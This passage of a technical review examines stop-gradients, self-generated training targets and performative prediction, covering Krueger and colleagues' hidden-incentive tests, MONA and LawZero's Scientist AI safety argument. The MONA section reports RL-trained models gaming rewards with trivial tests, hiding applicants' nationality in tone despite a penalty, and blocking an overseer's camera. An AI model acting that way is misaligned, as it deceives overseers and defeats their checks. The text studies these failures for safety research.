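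These findings are compatible, because the figures from Krishna and colleagues are medians. Even in their unsolved group, 30% of the states tested at step 512 had a factor below 1, so some may have been settling. Shi and colleagues' results also imply that at most 1.8% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles can be permanently stuck, because their TRMs produced a correct answer at some point for all the others when given up to about 6,400 steps per puzzle. On a set of hard mazes, however, extra steps produced no more solutions, and 8.4% remained unsolved.

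Shi and colleagues could often free a stuck network by changing the puzzle instead of the network's state. They wrote a tentative digit into an empty cell and started again. At the wrong resting point described above, the extra digit made the next update change the state by 22.5%, and the network then reached the correct solution. Searching over such changes raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 99.7% without retraining. For smaller networks on 4 × 4 Sudoku, they gave a computer-assisted proof that changing the input can make a wrong stable resting point disappear.

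Some refinement networks never settle into a fixed state. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews studies in which the state circles, drifts or repeats a cycle. In one study, networks with the same architecture, training objective and performance ended up with different kinds of motion. So even a target that comes from the data doesn't determine the landscape by itself.

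None of these faults is a sign of landscape shaping, because wrong resting points and unstable solutions make the later steps less successful. If a network with self-generated targets had a strange landscape, that alone wouldn't show that the targets caused it, because networks with external targets have strange landscapes too.

### Comparing the two kinds of target

Researchers have begun using self-generated targets for refinement in language models. A looped language model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it chooses the next word. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) trains an intermediate pass to match the model's own final pass, and reports better mathematical reasoning in models of two sizes. *The Teacher Is Already Inside* (2026) also trains a looped model, but takes the targets from a frozen copy of the model's initial parameters, so they are external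 to the model being trained. It also trains the final pass rather than an intermediate one, so comparing the two papers' results wouldn't isolate the effect of the target's source.

No published study seems to directly compare the two kinds of target for the answers of a single refinement network. TRM's halting experiment is the closest, but it removed a self-generated target instead of replacing it and measured only accuracy.

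A direct comparison could use a network whose intermediate states are readable drafts, as in *Flow Reasoning Models*. Three versions would start from the same parameters and detach the same inputs. The first would train every step on the correct solution. The second would train each step on the network's own next draft, except the last step, which would train on the correct solution. The third would match the second but take its draft targets from a frozen, already trained copy. Since the second and third both use drafts as targets, a difference between them would suggest an effect of the targets changing with the network.

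Final accuracy wouldn't be enough to show shaping, since better early drafts can raise it without any. Researchers could instead calculate the gradient that detaching removes, without training on it, and check whether the early drafts move in the direction it would push them. In the earlier example where the later steps turn $z_1$ into $2.5 + 0.5z_1$, that gradient and the matching loss push $z_1$ in opposite directions. If early drafts consistently moved in the missing gradient's direction, even when this made them less accurate, that would be evidence of shaping. The version trained on correct solutions would show how much of this agreement arises from shared parameters alone.

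## Constructed tests: do detached learners exploit their influence on later inputs?

Landscape shaping is hard to look for in a refinement network because we don't know in advance what a shaped early draft would look like. Some researchers have instead built tiny environments in which one known action makes the learner's later task easier but carries a known penalty, so they can check which training methods teach the learner to take that action. In these tests, the learner's influence passes through an environment rather than through intermediate states.

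### Making the next task easier

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, contains two such tests. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every time step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the lever, the other number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

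Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just above 0.5 for the lever adds about 0.25 to the present error and removes 1 from the next, so a learner that always does this lowers its average error to 1.25 by changing the task. The gradient of the present error reflects only the increase, so ordinary training should keep the prediction at 0.

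The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which should make training ignore everything but the present reward. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because cooperating lowers the present reward and increases only later rewards.

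Plain gradient learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, regularly replacing the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now failed, even though their own updates were as short-sighted as before. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and when selection was frequent, which gave the procedure more chances to copy that learner.

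Selection used only the reward in the last round of each interval, but that reward also reflects earlier behaviour because learners tend to repeat their actions. A learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its present reward is about 0, while a habitual defector's is about −0.5. Ranking learners by present reward therefore favours cooperators even when selection follows every round.

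A longer time horizon can have the same effect without this correlation. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

### Cooperation without selection

Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, the target for each action's score is just the present reward, so it doesn't depend on the learner's own estimates. The learner acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher score. In 3 of the 5 runs reported in the main text, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

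This happens because the scores are averages over the whole history. While the learner prefers to defect, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, and while it prefers to cooperate, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. The averages therefore compare defecting in bad circumstances with cooperating in good ones, which makes cooperating look better than it is.

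If we ignore the rounds just after a change of preference, we estimate that the two scores balance at about −0.05 when the learner cooperates 89% of the time. If the score for defecting rises above that, the learner defects more and gets more rewards of −0.5, so that score falls again. In the failed runs, both scores stayed near −0.07. The same calculation gives a second stable pattern in which the learner always prefers to defect, with scores of −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating. The runs that passed ended at about −0.45 and −0.92.

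Krueger and colleagues saw the failure only when they gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and began the game as if it had just cooperated. With that start, 10 of 30 learners ended up mostly cooperating, whereas every learner defected without it. In longer runs, the cooperating learners were still mostly cooperating after 50,000 rounds.

This is weak evidence about how often such failures occur, but it shows that they can occur without a gradient through the environment or a self-generated target. The rewards came from outside, and the learner could not change the rule that produced them. However, its earlier actions determined the circumstances in which it tried each action.

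### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and each moves to the next copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its own results relative to the others'. If there are more learners than steps between selections, the next selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

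Context swapping brought the results of both tests back to nearly the level of plain training, and none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of only 10 learners with selection after every round, where the cooperation rate still reached up to 20%.

It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where a small network predicted which of 10 types of article a user would click and the site showed its top prediction. Seeing an article made that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. So the network could become more accurate by making its audience easier to predict.

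The simulation makes users' interests and the audience drift even under ordinary training. Population-based training, with 20 learners selected for accuracy every 10 steps, made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the audience change faster and users' interests change further. Better prediction does not fully explain this, because among equally accurate learners, those from population-based training caused more drift once accuracy was above 60%, though less below that.

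Context swapping made no clear difference to the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the audiences in different copies become different, so what a learner learns about one audience may be wrong for the next. Refinement networks would probably have a similar problem. Context swapping would mean having a different network finish each early draft, which can't work if each network encodes its intermediate states in its own way.

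*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, considers giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models. The main difficulty is that the test was built to evaluate learning algorithms, and a trained model needs a source for its goal, such as the prompt. A model might also cooperate only because it imitates the far-sighted people in its training text. One comment on the post calls this a central obstacle, and another suggests testing models on material far from their training data, such as text in an invented language.

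### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In the supervised test, the lever changes a number other than the one the learner is predicting. A self-generated target is more like a forecast that changes its own outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

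The usual response to such changes is to retrain the model on newer data. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Each round of retraining computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining fits the new model to data that the previous model produced and treats those data as fixed, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient on $D$. Retraining can stop only at a *performatively stable* model, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that model produces.

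*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that retraining can converge to the model with the highest loss, once the model's influence on the data is counted. For example, suppose that forecasting heads with probability $p$ makes a coin's real probability of heads $0.5 + 0.75(p - 0.5)$, and that each retraining sets the forecast to the real probability produced by the last one. A first forecast of 0.9 is then followed by 0.8, 0.725 and 0.669, and the forecasts converge to 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 1 would make the real probability 0.875 and halve the error to 0.125.

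This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that information about consequences will always reach the network despite a stop-gradient. The forecast affects its own target, and many rounds of retraining carry that effect forward, yet the forecast moves towards 0.5. If retraining were also selecting forecasts for their consequences, the forecast would move away from 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

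$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the squared error of the coin forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.75, so each round leaves three quarters of the distance. The guarantee resembles van der Werf and colleagues' condition for delayed copies, since both require the pull towards the target to outweigh the target's movement.

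If the data can change abruptly, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

When a model's influence is weak, exploiting it also gains little. Under slightly different conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within a distance of $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. These proofs require the loss to curve upwards in the parameters, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes how the data respond to a network's predictions instead of its parameters.

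### Which accurate forecast training reaches

Treutlein and Hudson apply these ideas to AI systems that forecast events. For a forecast $p$ that makes the real probability $f(p)$, the full derivative of the expected squared error is

$$2\big(p - f(p)\big) + (1 - 2p)\,f'(p).$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the real probability. Detaching removes the second term. When $p$ is above 0.5 and a higher forecast makes the event more likely, this second term pushes the forecast up, as in the earlier example of the false announcement of 1.

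A program can remove this term without an explicit stop-gradient. If training draws an outcome $Y$, either 0 or 1, and differentiates $(p - Y)^2$, the derivative is $2(p - Y)$, which averages to the first term alone. If training instead treats the forecast as an action and uses policy gradients, which make actions more likely when they score well, it also optimises the forecast's influence. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the expected score is the same in both cases. You therefore can't tell from the loss function alone whether a training method is detached.

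As the earlier bank-run example showed, detaching leaves open which accurate forecast training will reach. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for the probability of a run after a published forecast $p$:

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The slope of $f$ is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so detached training settles at 10% or 90% and moves away from 60%. If the forecast starts at 50%, the bank ends up with a 10% risk of a run, and if it starts at 70%, the risk ends up at 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the safer forecast.

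Without the stop-gradient, forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected error, 0.054, but would raise the real risk to 94.6%. Detached training does not push the learner towards that forecast, though it can still reach the harmful 90% forecast by accident.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate when forecasts influence events. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If the forecast's influence is bounded, changing the scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for events with two possible outcomes, but not for events with more. Most existing work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no influence, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

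Spreading the influence over many forecasters also reduces the conflict. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a prediction market in which each trader is scored individually but only the weighted average forecast affects the event. With squared-error scoring, a trader with 1% of the weight has an incentive to misreport by at most half a percentage point, if the real probability moves one for one with the average. As in context swapping, each learner's result then depends mostly on things it doesn't control.

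### Approval in place of later rewards

A learner that ignores the future can't be useful in tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to supply the missing foresight from outside. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to a high total of present and later rewards. MONA instead trains the agent to choose, in state $s$, the action

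$$\arg\max_a\;\big[r(s,a) + A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is an overseer's approval. The approval estimates how useful the action will be later, but the overseer gives it without observing what actually follows.

The overseer takes the place of the critic in the earlier example with states a and b. MONA would favour a only if the overseer could predict a's advantage for the later steps. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action can gain by controlling the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. So it may still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

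The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Across ten runs per method, ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and code that passed them but failed better tests. MONA earned less of the measured reward but produced better code.

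In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationality label, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's decisions didn't change.

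Of these tests, this one comes closest to landscape shaping in a large network. The rewritten text is an intermediate state, and ordinary training changed it because of its effect on a later step. A penalty for mentioning nationality made little difference. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding such mentions, the model still hid the information in its tone.

In the third setting, a simple program moved boxes around a small grid. It was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, but could get twice the reward by blocking a camera and pushing in both. It was more likely to learn to block the camera when training counted rewards over a longer horizon. When noise was added to the approval, the program needed longer horizons to perform well, but even with heavy noise, there was at least one horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

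*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original neural-network experiments in this grid. Ordinary training led to the exploit 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, those rates were 0% and 99.9%. The approval in that comparison came from an exact calculation of what a well-behaved program would do, which no real overseer could supply.

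### When the approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more practical source of approval in the loan task. After the model rewrote an application, a frozen model made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the rewrite. Each step was still trained only on its own reward, but the hidden information returned because the rewriting model learned to describe applicants in a tone that led the frozen model to use their nationality.

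The frozen model was an external source by the definition used so far, since training could not change it. The earlier step still got credit for what happened later, because the model's approval scored the later result and training used that score to choose what to write. In this case, it therefore made no difference whether the target was external or self-generated.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several sources of approval between an overseer's own judgement and a full replay of the outcome, and expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes. Even approval based purely on prediction can reintroduce the problem. If an overseer took its approval from a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly expect a high reward and bid the approval up. The overseer would then reward the exploit without understanding it.

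Heath tested approval from a trained classifier instead. One model estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another how likely it was to be part of the exploit, and the approval was the difference. The best run had no exploits but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to use an exploit. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. The second model also needs examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody has recognised one.

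Even when the approval is sound, MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as code that lists the answers its tests expect. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer wouldn't have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of 2025.

### From toy settings to refinement networks

The failures in these tests came from different parts of training. Population-based training copied whole learners based on results that their earlier actions had improved. The Q-learner learned its estimates from situations it had created. In the loan task, the learner's influence got back into training through the approval. Only the Q-learner failed without a step that ranked outputs or learners by their later effects, and it needed an artificial start to do so. Retraining on performative data, the closest counterpart to matching a self-generated value, did not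 exploit its influence.

The tests probably overstate how easily selection produces this behaviour. In the supervised test, a learner only had to raise one number above 0.5, and the benefit came one step later. In a large network, a useful change to an early state might involve thousands of numbers, and such a change would rarely arise by chance for selection to act on.

A pass, however, is weak evidence about large networks. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests had only one or two adjustable numbers, so they could not have planned ahead even if planning would have helped. In the supervised test, each prediction also had its own adjustable number, so the test couldn't show the effect of shared weights, which Demski thought might let manipulation take hold. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that although their method removes the reward for multi-step exploits, a model that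 has learned to pursue them for some other reason may continue to do so.

Researchers could close part of this gap by running the supervised test inside a refinement network. The first step would have a known best output of 0, and any output above 0.5 would make the second step's task easier. They could train the network with detached inputs and compare external targets, targets from the network's own later output, and scores from a critic. Based on the results so far, we expect the critic to push the first output above 0.5 and the external target to leave it at 0. When the target is the network's own later output, the result may depend on how many weights the two steps share.

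## A safety design that relies on stop-gradients: LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a large, general system, unlike the tiny learners in those tests. The system is meant to predict outcomes without steering them, and its design stops gradients in two places. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal safety argument for the central component, the Scientist AI Predictor. The argument sets requirements for a training method but doesn't give a complete one. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026.

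### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Predictor is a neural network that receives a question and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

Training aims at a Bayesian posterior. A prior, $P_0$, assigns a probability to every possible theory of how the world works. Each theory is then reweighted by how probable it makes a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records. If two theories start out equally likely, and the data have a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other, their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The prior and the data determine a single posterior, $P_n$, for every well-defined question. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so the network, $Q$, learns to approximate it.

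Most human text enters the dataset as a record that somebody made a claim. When the Flat Earth Society asserts that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the dataset records only that the society asserted this. The claim itself is treated as a hidden statement, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true.

Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If people later observe those effects, their observations can enter only the dataset of a later training run. The Predictor can still forecast the effects when asked about them. LawZero illustrates the danger of rewarding a predictor for its effects with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then makes the forecast accurate by throwing the game.

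Separate code, called the Scaffold, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

### Consequence invariance in a random walk

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance, a mathematical version of the informal rule against rewards for consequences. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its prediction never changes when the future events in a question are rearranged in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged.

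Their example is a number $z$ that moves up or down by 1 at every step. The probability of moving up equals the system's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Suppose the Predictor forecasts 0.75 whenever $z$ is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above 5. The number drifts to 5 and stays nearby, and all the forecasts are accurate. But exchanging up and down turns $z$ into $-z$, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

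$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z).$$

If it forecasts 0.75 at 3, it must forecast 0.25 at −3. The steering predictor forecasts 0.75 at both, so it breaks the rule.

The rule prevents the Predictor from favouring one of two mirror-image outcomes, but it doesn't prevent all steering. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor steering towards 0 from both sides satisfies the equation. A predictor that steers every positive $z$ towards 5 and every negative $z$ towards −5 also satisfies it. How much the rule protects in practice depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether questions can express them, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

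A newly initialised network will almost certainly break the rule, so LawZero applies it to the training process instead. For any rearrangement $\sigma$, an update from $Q$ to $Q'$ must be exactly as likely as the rearranged update from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$. A network that happens to lean towards 5 must be as likely to keep that lean as its mirror image is to keep leaning towards −5. This condition doesn't remove the lean, so the objective has to do so by penalising any difference from the posterior, which is itself consequence-invariant.

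### Where the stop-gradients go

The Predictor has to answer questions about the effects of its own published answers, such as how likely a bank run would be if the system published a forecast of 30%. Training may therefore simulate the system publishing a forecast, depositors reacting and the bank failing. Bengio and colleagues require that no gradient flow back through the published forecast into the Predictor. This removes the part of the gradient that would reward a forecast for making the outcome easier to predict.

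In the earlier bank-run example, several forecasts would be accurate, and the starting point of detached training determined which one the network learned. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes training LawZero's Predictor on questions about what would happen if the system output $q$, for many values of $q$. Each question has its own answer, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose between the accurate forecasts. The Scaffold then looks for values of $q$ that would prove accurate and chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. People can inspect that choice, which they can't do when it depends on where training started. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to evaluate such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

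The other stop-gradient separates what the Predictor believes about the past from what it predicts about the future. Bengio and colleagues suggest a loss of the form

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

For example, $Q_{\text{past}}$ might include the probability, based on completed trials, that a drug works, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ the probability that it will help a patient next year. The first part of the loss fits the belief about the drug to the data. The second part trains the forecast to agree with that belief, which the stop-gradient holds constant. Without the stop-gradient, training could change the belief about the drug to make the forecast easier to fit.

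Bengio and colleagues present this loss as one sufficient way to follow the informal rule against rewarding consequences. They say they have "not yet analyzed whether this is enough" for the mathematical version.

The loss has an advantage over temporal-difference learning, where later predictions are the targets for earlier ones. Here beliefs about the past are the targets for predictions about the future, and predictions about the future are never targets for beliefs about the past. Information can still bypass the stop-gradient through targets within $J_{\text{past}}$ and through weights that both parts of the loss share. The analysis of these two routes below is inferred from the design and is not a result that Bengio and colleagues report.

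### Targets that the Predictor supplies

When a record shows that someone claimed a compound has a certain property, training must also cover the hidden statement that the compound really has it. A module called the Explainer proposes these hidden statements, but the Predictor itself supplies their truth values and then learns from those values. This part of the target therefore changes as the network learns, even though the dataset is fixed.

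Suppose the Predictor treats half of a source's possible claims as true, and expects the source to publish 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. It then predicts that the source will publish 60% of all the claims. It would also predict 60% if the two rates were swapped, so publication records alone can't be used to tell which version is right. A published claim has a 75% chance of being true in the first version and a 25% chance in the second. The truth values the Predictor generates will tend to confirm whichever version it starts near. If the prior treats the two versions as equally likely, the posterior probability that a published claim is true is 50%, which neither version gives.

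Real data would contain more than a single source's publications. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden statement to keep its intended meaning because it also has to fit measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and claims by other people. In the example, measuring even a few of the claimed properties would favour one version. These measurements would play the same role as the outcome after state C in the A-B-C example. Bengio and colleagues treat adequate anchoring as an assumption to test.

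An earlier version of the plan, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), suggests another source of self-generated targets. It has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions and is trained partly on samples from the world model. One of several candidate training methods is the GFlowNet, a network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. If the object is a theory and its score is its prior probability times the probability it gives the data, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior.

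Some GFlowNet losses are local. For each partial object $s$, the network estimates a flow $F(s)$. If every partial object can be reached in only one way, the flow should equal the total score of all the finished objects that can grow from $s$. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, which the network takes with probability $P(s' \mid s)$, one such loss is

$$\big(\log [F(s)\,P(s' \mid s)] - \log F(s')\big)^2.$$

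At the last step, the actual score replaces $F(s')$. At every earlier step, the network matches two of its own estimates.

Suppose two theories begin with statement $a$ and have scores of 3 and 1, while the only theory that begins with $b$ has a score of 2. The correct flows are 4 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the network should begin with $a$ two thirds of the time. If it initially estimates a flow of 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, it will begin with $a$ only one third of the time. Training the last steps raises the estimate for $a$ to 4, and training the first step then raises the probability of beginning with $a$ to two thirds. This works with or without a stop-gradient on $F(s')$.

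The first step therefore changes because of what later steps can do with it. This is landscape shaping in the narrow sense, and here it is the purpose of the method. It differs from steering the world because the score measures how plausible a theory is and how well it explains fixed data. Other GFlowNet losses compare a whole sequence of steps with the final score and need no estimates at intermediate points. The argument in the 2025 proposal uses no equations and specifies no particular loss, and the 2026 paper leaves the objective abstract, so the finished system might not use local matching.

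The score can also depend on the network. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the inference machine may have to estimate how probable the data are under each theory. If a theory requires too much computation, the machine will tend to underestimate that probability. In the example of the two theories, if the machine returns 0.2 instead of 0.8 for the better one, that theory's posterior probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

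They see this as useful in general, and use it to explain why chemistry is a better guide to large molecules than quantum physics is. But it means the system would favour theories partly for how well its own later computations can handle them. A theory that is easy to compute with but misses a rare hazard could displace a harder one that includes it. Detaching wouldn't prevent this, because the system uses the estimate as a score to choose between theories.

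### Weights that both parts share

In the drug example, suppose the data support a probability of 0.5 that the drug works, and patients take it 80% of the time. The correct forecast that it will help a patient is then 0.4. If the network has separate weights for the belief and the forecast, training reaches both values.

Now suppose a single weight $w$ has to serve as both. The gradient of $J_{\text{past}}$, using half the squared error, is $w - 0.5$. The gradient of $J_{\text{future}}$ is $w - 0.8w$, because the stop-gradient holds the target fixed. They cancel at

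$$w = \frac{0.5}{1.2} \approx 0.42,$$

so the forecast has changed the belief about the drug even though no gradient passed through the belief's output. Without the stop-gradient, $w$ would settle at about 0.48, closer to the correct belief. In this case the stop-gradient makes the distortion worse.

Real networks have many weights and could represent both values. But predictions about the past and the future may share many of those weights, especially since Bengio and colleagues want predictions about the future to reuse the causal mechanisms that explain the past. Detaching $Q_{\text{past}}$ blocks one part of the gradient, but training on the future can still change the shared weights. Using a separate network for the future, which takes the first one's outputs as input, would avoid this sharing, but the second network would have to relearn some of what the first already represents.

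The distortion in the example comes from prediction error and would be the same whether the drug's success was good or bad for anyone. So shared weights alone don't create an incentive for the Predictor to steer events. But they can cause correlated errors across many answers, which matters for LawZero's safety argument.

### The end of training and the path to it

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two safe points, a random network and the posterior. Neither has coherent goals, so the difficulty is to keep the network from acquiring goals during training.

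LawZero's reply about the end point is that the objective has only one minimiser. Bengio and colleagues require the loss to be zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, so both wrong answers in the published-claims example, 75% and 25%, would have a positive loss. But whoever designs the objective has to make sure it meets this requirement. A loss built from the Predictor's own truth values could fail to do so, since both answers were stable in that example.

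Bengio and colleagues name two further problems in their 2025 proposal. The first is that a question that assumes something impossible has no unique posterior, so any answer would satisfy the objective. A hidden agent could exploit that freedom, so they want to exclude such questions. The second problem is that a network that never tries a good theory during training may give it too little probability, and no finite search is guaranteed to find every good theory.

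If training approaches the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues need an extra assumption to conclude that this level of safety is enough, because the risks from many releases could add up to a large risk even if each is acceptable on its own.

Their reply that the data are fixed covers the whole path. Since no reaction to the Predictor's answers can enter the dataset during a run, the Predictor can't lower its loss by changing the world, and training can't reward the footballer's strategy. Fixing the data is probably the strongest protection in the design, but it doesn't fix the hidden truth values, and it covers only one run. A later dataset may include events that earlier answers influenced. Training on it would resemble the repeated retraining in the previous section, where a forecast's influence could still affect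 the result.

Their remaining reply, which also concerns the path, is that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with the Scaffold's checks in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. They measure that risk using the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal is outside the guarantee. They then sort all predictors into narrow bands by their loss and prove that, at every point in training,

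$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a million random predictors in any band is dangerous, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. If training can make them a million times as common, the bound is 1, so it gives no protection.

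The proof is a short averaging argument, so the theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. To show why $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

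Shared weights would undermine this independence. If 1% of predictors have a distorted belief that causes all 10,000 errors, then 1% will make all of them. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by requiring training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so a predictor that underestimates risk everywhere should have a higher loss and become less likely as training proceeds. They also acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks with the same loss share.

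They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Self-generated targets and shared weights make such accidents more plausible, because both can produce systematic errors even when harm isn't rewarded. The theorem still holds, but with a larger $C_{\text{bad}}$. Nobody can yet compute either number directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

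### How LawZero proposes to test it

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that dangerous networks are rare by training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would prove little. This is partly because random networks almost never have a low loss, so ordinary sampling can't measure how common dangerous networks are at the low losses that matter most late in training. The researchers mention sampling methods from statistical physics as a possible way to find networks with such low losses.

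To investigate $C_{\text{bad}}$, they would compare networks with the same loss and check whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the gradients or the state of the optimiser, predicts which networks are dangerous. The test could use harmless stand-ins for danger. A strong predictor would mean that training could concentrate on dangerous networks without an explicit reward for doing so. Adding noise to training might reduce this concentration, though they note that its effect on $C_{\text{bad}}$ is unknown.

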